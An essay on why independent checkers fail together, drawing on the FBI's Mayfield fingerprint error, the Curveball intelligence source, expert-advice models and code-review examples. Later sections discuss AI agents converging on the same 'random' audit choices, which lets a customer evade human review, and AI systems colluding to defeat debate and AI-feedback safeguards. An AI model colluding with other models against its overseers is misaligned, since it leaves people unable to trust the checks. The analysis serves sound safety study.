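The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006) attributes the error partly to bad luck. About ten points where a ridge ends or splits were in nearly the same positions on Mayfield's finger as on Daoud's. Searching the prints of 47 million people makes such a coincidence more likely, because the computer looks for the closest resemblance whether or not the right person is in the database, and Daoud was not in it.

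The examiners then made matters worse by reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print. They had found ten real resemblances, but they marked five more in blurred parts of the print, where Mayfield's finger had features that Daoud's turned out not to have. The upper left of the print didn't match Mayfield at all, and they explained this as a separate touch, perhaps by someone else.

### What a blind check would have changed

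In a blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. The FBI asked seven outside experts to review the case, and several thought that knowing the earlier verdict had "tainted" Massey's and Wieners's work. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that it had. Massey refused to be interviewed and had left no notes. But he had waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and colleagues said that another examiner's opinion wouldn't have swayed him. Moses, who had no colleagues at the FBI to offend, made the same mistake.

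Moses's error is good evidence that examiners could make the mistake without pressure from colleagues. It is weaker evidence about the effect of knowing the verdict, because Moses knew it too. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review.

A blind check would have removed this expectation, but Massey would still have had the same two confusingly similar prints and might still have matched them. However, the Inspector General learned that two other FBI examiners had looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, and that one of them didn't believe the separate-touch explanation. An examiner without a verdict to confirm would have had less reason to explain those differences away.

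Even a rational checker who fears nobody can become useless once he knows the first verdict. Suppose half the changes in a batch are flawed, Ines judges 85 per cent of them correctly and Paul 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Paul hears that Ines has passed a change that looks flawed to him. This would happen with 12 out of 100 flawed changes (she misses 15, and he sees the flaw in 12 of those) and with 17 out of 100 sound ones (she passes 85, and he wrongly sees a flaw in 17 of those). The change is therefore more likely to be sound, and if Paul wants to be right, he should drop his objection. For the same reason, he should follow Ines when she reports a flaw that he can't see.

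So Paul always repeats what Ines said, and 15 of every 100 flawed changes get two approvals. If he reported his own view without hearing hers, only three would. But there would be more false alarms, because the two would hold up 32 of every 100 sound changes instead of 15.

### How to hide a verdict

Hiding the first verdict takes more than leaving a name off a form. At the time of the Mayfield case, the FBI verified only matches, so an examiner who received a pair of prints to verify could infer that another examiner had already matched them. She also knew that verifiers usually agreed with the first examiner. Wieners had become unit chief in 2001, and in thousands of identifications since then he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. This could mean that the first examiners were careful or that the verifiers rarely caught mistakes.

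An internal FBI team proposed giving verifiers some decoy prints, with up to 10 per cent of the blind packages containing no match. The Inspector General liked the idea but noticed that a verifier would know when to be careful, because the team wanted one blind verification for each case report and the remaining matches verified in the usual way. The decoys would work better if they could turn up in any verification.

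The FBI then found that convincing decoys took too long to make. It began sending out several kinds of real cases for blind checking instead, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). If an examiner reaches a conclusion about only one print in a case, a second examiner checks it blind, whether the first verdict was a match, an exclusion or "inconclusive". A supervisor picks someone from another team, who is less likely to have overheard anything, and gives them an unmarked photograph. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the first verdict from the package. Most matches in cases with several prints still go to a verifier who knows the first verdict, because the FBI mainly uses blind checks for cases where a mistake is most likely.

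### Revealing the facts in stages

Blind verification wouldn't have stopped the backwards reasoning, because a blind verifier also sees the suspect's print. She needs it for the comparison, but she can see it later. The FBI now requires examiners to study the print from the crime scene and record its features before they look at the suspect's. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph, so that the first record stays unchanged.

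Such a record would probably have helped in the Mayfield case. Before Green saw any candidates, he had marked seven features of the print for the computer search, and none of the five false features was among them. A reviewer with a full record of what Green had seen at that stage could have asked why he saw the extra features only after he had Mayfield's print beside him.

Some experimental evidence supports this order of work. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, asked examiners whether prints were good enough to compare. Examiners were more likely to say yes when they saw a print next to one that didn't match it than when they saw it alone.

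Facts about a suspect can also sway an examiner. When Green and Massey matched the print, they didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim or that he had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. By mid-April, when the Spanish police reported that the print wasn't Mayfield's, the laboratory knew both facts. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, although the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners mattered more.

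Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the well-known Mayfield case to test other examiners. Five experts had agreed to take part in an experiment within the following year, without being told when. For each expert, the researchers chose a pair of prints that that expert had declared a match in 2000. A colleague then presented the pair as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone. Only one expert still called them a match. Three said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

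Dror and colleagues tested only five experts, and had no comparison group that re-examined its old cases without the story. Some of the five might have changed their minds anyway, though two other experts who examined all five pairs without any story called every one a match. The story was also unusually strong, since telling the experts that the match was known to be wrong amounted to giving them another verdict. In a later experiment, published in 2009, fingerprint specialists who were given another expert's conclusions reached fewer definite conclusions than a control group, and fewer wrong ones. Outside information evidently can change what experts decide, but it doesn't always lead them to the error one would expect.

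A laboratory should not withhold every fact about a case. Wieners asked the Spanish police what surface the print had been on and how they had made it visible, because both affect how a print is distorted. Mayfield's religion was irrelevant to reading the ridges. A software company could make the same distinction by showing Ines from the start which systems a change affects, but withholding the author's name and Paul's opinion until she has written down what the code allows a customer to do.

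### Many reports from one informant

Examiners who don't know each other's verdicts, and know nothing about the suspect, can still all depend on one piece of bad evidence. This happened on a much larger scale before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, could produce them in mobile units, and had a larger programme than before the 1991 Gulf War. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from the WMD Commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that the judgements about biological weapons had rested mainly on a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

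His influence went well beyond the estimate. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, both main official inquiries found that Secretary of State Colin Powell's claim to the United Nations about biological weapons came chiefly from Curveball, whose information had reached the CIA only indirectly. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that the Commission thought he even affected assessments of matters on which he claimed no inside knowledge.

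An official can become too confident in a claim when several agencies repeat it from one informant. Suppose the official starts out thinking that the claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an informant is four times as likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80 per cent. Three reports from three unconnected informants multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to more than 98 per cent. If all three reports come from the same informant, the probability should stay at 80 per cent. An official who doesn't know where the three agencies got their reports may well believe the higher figure. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to hide their informants' names, but their secrecy makes this mistake easier to make.

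Keeping the analysts apart would not have solved the problem, because each of them would still have read Curveball's claims. The WMD Commission found no sign that the analysts had distorted the evidence, and concluded that they had told the president what they believed. They needed a second source with no link to Curveball, or at least a serious attempt to test him. The Commission found that the military intelligence service responsible for his reports had not even tried to validate him.

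Ines and Paul had a milder version of this problem when they both worked from the same wrong requirement. A manager would count two approvals, but should also ask how many separate sources of evidence they are based on.

### Two biased experts who report at the same time

Keeping checkers' verdicts separate can sometimes help even when the checkers share an interest. In Krishna and Morgan's basic model, the second expert hears the first before reporting, and adds nothing if both have the same bias. They also considered a version in which both experts report at the same time and the decision maker acts on the lower figure.

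In the example of the mayor and her bridge, suppose the right share of the budget is 0.40, expert 1 wants 0.425, expert 2 wants about 0.51, and the mayor goes by the lower of their two figures. If expert 1 expects expert 2 to tell the truth, he can't gain by lying. If he said 0.45, the lower figure would still be 0.40. If he said less than 0.40, the mayor would spend less, and he wants her to spend more. The same is true of expert 2, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the mayor is right to trust the lower figure.

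Suppose expert 2 hears expert 1's report before giving his own. Expert 1 says 0.425. Expert 2 could correct him, but he wants the mayor to spend even more, so he names 0.425 or higher and she spends 0.425. Expert 1 can count on this. If the mayor learns to subtract 0.025, he adds 0.05 instead, and she can again trust the advice only in broad bands. When the experts reported at the same time, expert 1 couldn't exaggerate successfully unless expert 2 did too, and hearing the figure first lets expert 2 go along with the exaggeration.

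But the honest equilibrium is fragile. As long as the mayor follows her rule, saying 0.425 never leaves expert 1 worse off than saying 0.40, whatever expert 2 does, and it leaves him better off if expert 2 also exaggerates. Two experts who reason this way will make her overspend without communicating. The rule also relies on the experts knowing the right share exactly. If honest experts sometimes err, the lower of their two figures will on average be too low. The mayor might then prefer to average the two figures, but then either expert can raise her spending on his own by exaggerating.

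In code review, the lower figure corresponds to a rule that one objection blocks the change. Suppose Ines and Paul, with their Friday bonus at stake, have to vote at the same time under this rule. Both objecting is an equilibrium, since neither can save the bonus by approving alone. Both approving is also an equilibrium, and it is the one they prefer. Voting simultaneously therefore makes it possible for them to object honestly, but they still have no reason to do so.

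### Keeping the advice from the public

Later economists have asked whether outsiders should see who gave what advice. *Secret Sequential Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2016) models two experts who don't care what the decision maker does but want a reputation for being right. They speak in turn, and the second always hears the first. If the public can see each expert's advice, and the first expert is usually right, the second repeats the first's advice. If the public sees only the final decision and how it turned out, the second expert's advice can change the decision in more cases. Bag and Sharma prove that, in their model, this secrecy never makes decisions worse and sometimes makes them better.

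Visser and Swank, whose work Bag and Sharma discuss, came to the opposite conclusion. In Visser and Swank's model, outsiders never find out whether the decision was right, so a committee looks competent by appearing to agree, and secrecy lets its members suppress their doubts. Bag and Sharma attribute the difference partly to the assumption that outsiders never find out. Their own result seems to better fit reviewers whose mistakes eventually come out as leaks, while Visser and Swank's may better fit auditors if nobody ever tests their reports.

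Bag and Sharma's second expert knows the first one's advice even under secrecy, so none of this is an argument for or against blind verification. It is more relevant to a reviewer who has a doubt but is afraid to be the only one to object. She may speak up if her manager hears the objection and the rest of the team never learns who raised it.

### AI agents that read the same number

An operator can easily stop AI agents from exchanging messages, but ensuring that nothing in their instructions leads them to the same choice is much harder. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that even an irrelevant identification number can lead agents to the same choice.

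In the main experiment, four copies of a model each decided whether to take part in an activity, without communicating. The ideal share taking part was one third, and the group's loss was the square of the difference between the actual share and that ideal. Each prompt included an ID, a very long number that had nothing to do with the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to behave as if they had divided this number by the largest possible ID and taken part if the result was below one third.

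This works well if every agent has its own random number. The results were very different when the numbers had something in common:

| ID that the four agents received | Average loss, GPT-6 Sol | Average loss, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A different random one each | 0.04–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| The same random one | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Different ones, created in the same millisecond | 0.385 | 0.368 |

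Four agents who each made an independent one-in-three choice would have an average loss of 0.056, and a group in which nobody ever took part would have 0.111. With a shared ID, all four agents made the same choice in about 90 per cent of groups, compared with about 20 per cent if they had chosen independently. The third row comes from a common type of ID that begins with the time it was created. Those IDs differed only in their later digits, and their early digits put them all well below a third, so nearly every agent took part.

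The agents applied the same habit to the same number and weren't trying to match, so this isn't tacit coordination. Telling them to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, since 61 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups with a shared ID were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18 per cent.

Checks often rely on random choice. Suppose a company has four AI reviewers and tells each to pick a third of all changes at random for a close reading. If they choose independently, about 80 per cent of changes will get at least one close reading. If all four apply the same rule to each change's number, only 33 per cent will, even though each reviewer has read its third. Using different models might not help much. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, but when they gave GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models the same IDs separately, the models made the same choice more than 90 per cent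 of the time when the target rate was a third or less.

They tested an audit directly by asking models to send a random 1 per cent of customer requests to a human. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol selected 17, all from the 18 whose IDs were in the lowest hundredth of the range. The rate looks about right, but a customer who knew the rule and could choose an ID could always avoid review. Three other models mostly selected too few requests.

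A simple remedy was to include a fresh random number in the prompt for each request. All four models then followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers required a review, so the test provides little evidence of how reliably the models would select rare cases over a longer period. A company could also use ordinary software instead of the models to make the selection.

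### What separation cannot do

Separating checkers doesn't undo what they have already learned in common, such as from the course that Ines and Paul both took. Hiding their verdicts doesn't prevent them from guessing each other's answers either, because people can settle on a focal point without communicating. The FBI's verifiers could have guessed the first verdict from experience alone. Sending them exclusions as well as matches makes that guess less reliable, but merely hiding the first examiner's conclusion would not.

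Checkers who can't talk to each other also can't combine what they know. Suppose Ines sees that a customer can change the number in a web address, and Paul, who is reading another file, sees that the server never checks who is requesting a record. Each assumes that another part of the program handles the problem, and approves. If they had talked, they would have quickly found that customers could open other people's records. Wolinsky, whose work Bag and Sharma cite, showed in a 2002 model that a decision maker can do better if she lets two experts with different information share some of it before they advise her, even though both are biased.

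In the Mayfield case, the FBI's laboratory already had some of the knowledge that could have prevented the error. The two examiners who had looked at the prints informally both had doubts. One didn't finish the comparison, and the other may have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. The Spanish laboratory, which had worked separately, reached the right answer about Mayfield by 13 April. Two days later, the FBI's laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" without asking the Spanish examiners for their reasons. Wieners flew to Madrid the following week to explain the FBI's position and didn't expect to hear the Spanish examiners' position.

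Checkers can get much of the benefit of both arrangements if they work apart first and talk afterwards. Each writes down a verdict and the reasons for it, and only then sees the other's. The written verdicts remain after the discussion, so a manager can see who changed their mind and why. The Inspector General worried that a verifier who disagreed might be "talked into" a match, and suggested that disputed cases go to new examiners who would start from the beginning. The FBI kept the discussion, and its examiners now exchange notes when they disagree. If they can't settle the matter, it goes to their superiors and, in the hardest cases, to a scientific board. If they settle on a match, another examiner has to verify it blind.

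## What happens when a remedy is applied to the wrong failure?

If Ines and Paul both want the Friday bonus, the company gains nothing by having them write down their verdicts separately, because both will write "approve". The procedure also takes time, and managers who believe in it may stop looking for the real problem.

### One hundred flawed changes

Suppose 100 flawed changes go to both reviewers, each reviewer notices 80 of the flaws, and one objection is enough to block a change. The number that get through depends on whether the two miss the same flaws and on what they do about the flaws they notice.

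- *Honest and independent.* Each reviewer misses a fifth of the flaws, whatever the other misses, so 4 get past both.
- *Shared interest.* Half the changes are due on a bonus Friday, and both reviewers keep quiet about anything they find in those 50. They check the other 50 honestly and independently, and 2 get past both. In all, 52 get through.
- *Shared blind spot.* Both report everything they notice, but they miss the same 20.
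- *Tacit coordination.* Forty of the changes break an obvious rule, such as the one against leaving a password in the code, and both reviewers notice and report all of these. Each also notices 40 of the other 60 flaws but says nothing, because neither expects the other to object. So 60 get through.

The company now tries one remedy at a time. For opposed incentives, it pays Ines for every real flaw she exposes, enough to outweigh both the bonus and the discomfort of objecting alone, and leaves Paul's pay unchanged. For forced diversity, it gives Paul a method that still catches 80 flaws but makes his misses unrelated to hers. For separated information, it stops each reviewer from seeing the other's verdict before voting.

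| Flaws that get through, out of 100 | No remedy | Ines gains by objecting | Independent methods | Separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and independent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared interest | 52 | 12 | 52 | 52 |
| Shared blind spot | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Tacit coordination | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

Paying Ines cuts the number of flaws that get through from 52 to 12, because she now reports 40 of the 50 Friday flaws. Paying her doesn't help with the blind spot, since she was already reporting everything she saw. Under tacit coordination, 20 is a cautious estimate, because Paul may start reporting his own doubts if he learns that Ines is going to object. If he does, and the two overlook the less obvious flaws independently, only about 7 get through.

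Independent methods fail in the second row because Paul doesn't report what his new method finds on a Friday. The result in the last row depends on both reviewers still expecting objections only to the obvious violations. Different methods could weaken that expectation, much as AI models matched less often when paired with a different model.

Separating the reviewers changes nothing in this table because neither was relying on the other's verdict. The company could also hide the release dates, so nobody knows which changes count towards the bonus. But if the reviewers responded by approving everything, all 100 flaws would get through.

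Reviewers can have two of these problems at once. Suppose Ines and Paul keep quiet on Fridays and also share the blind spot, and half of the 20 flaws they can't see fall on Fridays. Then 60 flaws get through. Independent methods alone would catch only 8 of them. If the company first pays both reviewers to report what they find, only 20 get through, and independent methods then catch 16 of those.

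All these figures depend on the rule that one objection blocks a change. If the company requires two objections, the reviewers with a shared interest let through 68 flaws, and paying only Ines stops none of them, because Paul's approval is enough to release the change.

### What the remedies cost in false alarms

Reviewers also block sound changes by mistake. Suppose the 100 flawed changes arrive among 900 sound ones, and each reviewer objects to 4 per cent of the sound ones. Paying Ines to report on Fridays then catches 40 more flaws and adds only 18 false alarms.

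Fixing the blind spot takes more work because it produces more false alarms. If Ines and Paul use the same scanner, they may share false alarms as well as misses, in which case they hold up 36 sound changes between them. With independent methods, they hold up about 71. The company then catches 16 more flaws but has to investigate 35 more false alarms.

A reward can also make a reviewer object too readily. If Ines earns *R* for a correct objection and pays a fine *F* for a wrong one, she gains by objecting whenever she thinks the chance of a flaw is above

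*F* / (*R* + *F*)

With a reward of $400 and a fine of $100, she should object to any change she thinks has more than a 20 per cent chance of being flawed.

This is worst when the company rewards a reviewer whose real problem is a blind spot. Suppose Ines starts objecting to 14 per cent, instead of 4 per cent, of the changes that look sound to her. That adds 90 false alarms and, by luck, stops about two of the 20 hidden flaws. A manager who counted only objections would think the reward had worked.

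### When the remedy is another checker

Managers who don't know why a check failed often add another checker. The new checker can introduce new faults and make the others less careful, as Scott Sagan warns about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*.

Ghaffarzadegan retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if one stops, but every engine can catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose an engine stops on one flight in 1,000 and catches fire on one in 100,000. A plane with one engine is lost about 101 times in 100,000 flights. The figure falls to 2.1 with two engines, then rises to 3 with three and 4 with four.

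With guards, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who works for the thieves. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers hire guards faster than they can supervise them, so more infiltrators get in and security falls. The managers then respond by hiring more guards.

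The other danger is that each guard leaves the work to the rest. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the numbers behind Sagan's argument. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level. If any one guard can stop an attack, the chance of stopping it is:

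| Number of guards | Minus 15 points for each added guard | Minus 15 per cent | Minus 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found no public data showing which column is closest to reality. He thought Sagan's assumption was the least plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. A larger force can also do things a small one can't, such as never leaving a guard alone with anything dangerous. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so having more colleagues might make them more willing to fight.

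In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) worked out when shirking cancels the benefit of adding another checker. Each checker chooses how much effort to make, and all receive the same punishment if an error gets through. A checker with more colleagues has less reason to try, because they will probably catch what she misses.

Whether adding reviewers helps depends on how the effort needed to halve a reviewer's miss rate changes as the rate falls. Suppose each halving takes the same extra effort, whether from 40 to 20 per cent or from 4 to 2. If one reviewer working alone would choose to miss 4 per cent of flaws, two reviewers will each choose to miss 20 per cent, and three will each choose to miss about 34 per cent. In every case about 4 per cent of flaws get past all the reviewers, so a company that pays for two more gets no extra protection. Another reviewer reduces the share of flaws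 that get through if each halving takes more effort than the last, and increases it if each takes less.

Different training wouldn't stop reviewers from shirking in this way. Rewarding each reviewer for every flaw they personally find could stop it, since Ines would get nothing for the flaws that Paul finds.

### Betting on what the other will say

Even a remedy that suits the failure can interfere with another remedy. Peer prediction, which pays checkers according to how their reports compare, works only if those reports are related.

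*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows that if bidders know something about one another that the seller doesn't, a well-designed auction can sometimes earn the seller as much as if he knew exactly what each bidder would pay. The auction does this by attaching a bet to each bidder's claim.

The same idea works outside auctions. Suppose a government is building a road for two firms. The road is worth either $100,000 or $60,000 to each firm, and only the firm itself knows which. The government wants to charge each firm the full value. If it simply asked, a firm with the higher value would claim the lower one and save $40,000. But both values depend on local trade, so there is an 80 per cent chance that they are the same.

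The government can therefore attach a bet to the lower claim. A firm that claims $60,000 gets $14,000 back if the other firm also claims $60,000, and pays $56,000 extra if the other claims $100,000. If the other firm is honest, the average result of the bet is:

- for an honest firm, 0.8 × $14,000 − 0.2 × $56,000 = 0
- for a lying firm, 0.2 × $14,000 − 0.8 × $56,000 = −$42,000

Lying saves $40,000 and costs $42,000, so both firms do best by telling the truth.

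The bets must grow as the relationship between the values weakens. If the chance that the values match is only 51 per cent, the refund must be about $1.03 million and the surcharge about $1.07 million, for a road worth at most $100,000. At 50 per cent, no bet works. Amarante notes in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (2003) that Robert had already proved the method also fails if bidders dislike risk or can't pay large losses.

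The firms can also beat the scheme together. If both claim $60,000, each gets the refund and pays $46,000 for a road that may be worth $100,000 to it. With the larger bets, the government would pay each firm nearly $970,000. The firms may not even need to discuss it, because a firm that expects the other to claim $60,000 does best by claiming the same.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) works out what a government should do if the parties can make such a deal and enforce it. In the model, the government can no longer use very large bets. It has to leave some of the gain to those who value the project highly, and often build less than would otherwise be best. When the parties' values are unrelated, collusion leaves the government no worse off, because the parties know nothing about each other that the government doesn't. When the values almost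 always match, the government can come close to the ideal outcome by refusing to build if the claims differ, which they rarely do.

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, found that when there are more than two parties, the government can usually do as well as if they couldn't collude, even when their values are related. Their method fixes what the government gets and leaves the parties to bear the consequences of any manipulation. A company probably couldn't do this with code reviewers, because it would have to charge them for the damage from every leak, and one leak could cost more than they earn in a lifetime.

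### Scores that punish useful differences

Suppose the company scores reviewers by how much more often their verdicts match than they would if shuffled at random among the changes. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 changes are flawed and, for simplicity, that no reviewer raises a false alarm.

| Pair of reviewers | Flaws that both report | Flaws that get through | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same 20 | 80 | 20 | 0.147 |
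| Each misses 20, independently | 64 | 4 | 0.115 |
| Each misses a different 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Each finds a different 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |

The pair that shares a blind spot gets the highest agreement score, and the two specialists who divide the flaws between them get the lowest, although together they miss nothing. If pay depends on this score, reviewers have a reason to learn the same methods and look for the same flaws, which would undo the company's work to make them different. Moderate diversity conflicts less with the scheme, because reviewers with independent errors still agree about most flaws. Checking a sample of their verdicts against a trusted expert's would avoid the conflict, provided the expert can recognise the flaws that only one reviewer finds.

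Keeping checkers' information separate can also conflict with giving them opposed incentives. In Krishna and Morgan's model, two experts with opposite biases told the whole truth only when each could answer the other, while two experts with the same bias could be honest only if neither heard the other first. A company that keeps Ines from reading Paul's reasons also keeps her from exposing the mistakes in them. Letting them work separately first and talk afterwards avoids much of this conflict.

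### Seven ways to make an AI system safe

AI developers face the same choice when they combine safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely with seven conditions that might defeat them, to find out which techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions.

Collusion between AI systems is one of the seven conditions. Another is that judging a task may be no easier than doing it. This resembles a shared blind spot, because neither people nor models can then give reliable feedback. The broadest condition is that a model may learn to behave well in training but act dangerously in new situations.

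| Technique | Can collusion defeat it? | Can hard-to-judge tasks defeat it? | Can dangerous generalisation defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the model's answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback: another model rates them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate: two models argue before a human judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
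| Representation engineering: researchers alter a model's internal patterns | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts but has no goals | Unclear | No | No |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs | Doubtful | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai list it as not vulnerable in their summary table, but they say in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task might collude.

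Debate is meant to give models opposed incentives, since each gains by exposing the other's errors. If both models favor the same outcome for some other reason, the reward for winning may not keep them opposed. The peer-preservation study gives this worry some empirical support, although it tested graders and file managers rather than debaters.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI systems collude, and that collusion would defeat AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate. If the systems don't collude, each technique fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Overall, all three fail together about 5.1 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth technique with the same weakness reduces this only to 5.0 per cent. Adding one that collusion can't affect, and that also fails one time in ten, reduces it to 0.5 per cent.

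Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering for a similar reason. Representation engineering doesn't depend on AI systems checking one another, so collusion can't defeat it. It might miss a model that learned early in training to fake good behaviour, but debate might catch that model. However, their table marks both techniques as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and nobody yet knows whether debate works well in the most capable models.

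The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. A "yes" means a condition could make a technique fail, not that it probably will, so counting the yeses doesn't measure the risk. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which developers use alongside these techniques.

### How far a rival can cure a blind spot

In the first table, paying Ines had no effect on her blind spot. That assumption is too pessimistic if she misses some flaws because she stops looking too soon. Suppose 12 of the 20 shared misses would turn up in another afternoon of testing, and the other 8 involve a kind of attack she has never heard of. A reward that pays for the extra afternoon cuts the number that get through from 20 to 8.

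A rival also has reasons to search differently. Paul wants to know whether the change works, so he tries what customers normally do, while someone who earns money by breaking it will try what they shouldn't do. She can buy another scanner, take another course or ask a friend who specialises in permissions. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates likewise investigated both sides of a question at a lower cost than one neutral investigator. If the company offers the reward to outsiders too, people who already know about permission flaws have the most to gain by coming forward, so opposed incentives can bring in the different training that the company failed to provide.

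But paying people to think harder has a limited effect. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi for four common errors of reasoning, including anchoring (staying too close to an arbitrary starting number) and neglecting how rare something is. When the payment for correct answers was raised a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, the students took 40 per cent longer to answer but did only slightly better or no better at all. The largest gains came from relying less on their first intuition.

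Answering a reasoning problem is different from searching a program. Ines can run more tests or ask someone else, and the experiments don't show how much that would help. But they suggest that a reward won't help her much if she only rereads the same code in the same way.

A paid rival will also look for the flaws that are quickest to find. If her time is worth $100 an hour and each flaw earns $500, she has no financial reason to look for flaws that take more than five hours each. The company can pay more for rare or serious flaws, but it has to know which kinds it is missing, and a blind spot makes that hard.

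The rival also has to convince the manager who decides on the reward. If the manager took the same course as Ines and Paul, he may dismiss a permission flaw as harmless. If the written requirements allow any customer to open any record, he will reject the objection even if he understands it, and the next rival will learn not to look for such flaws.
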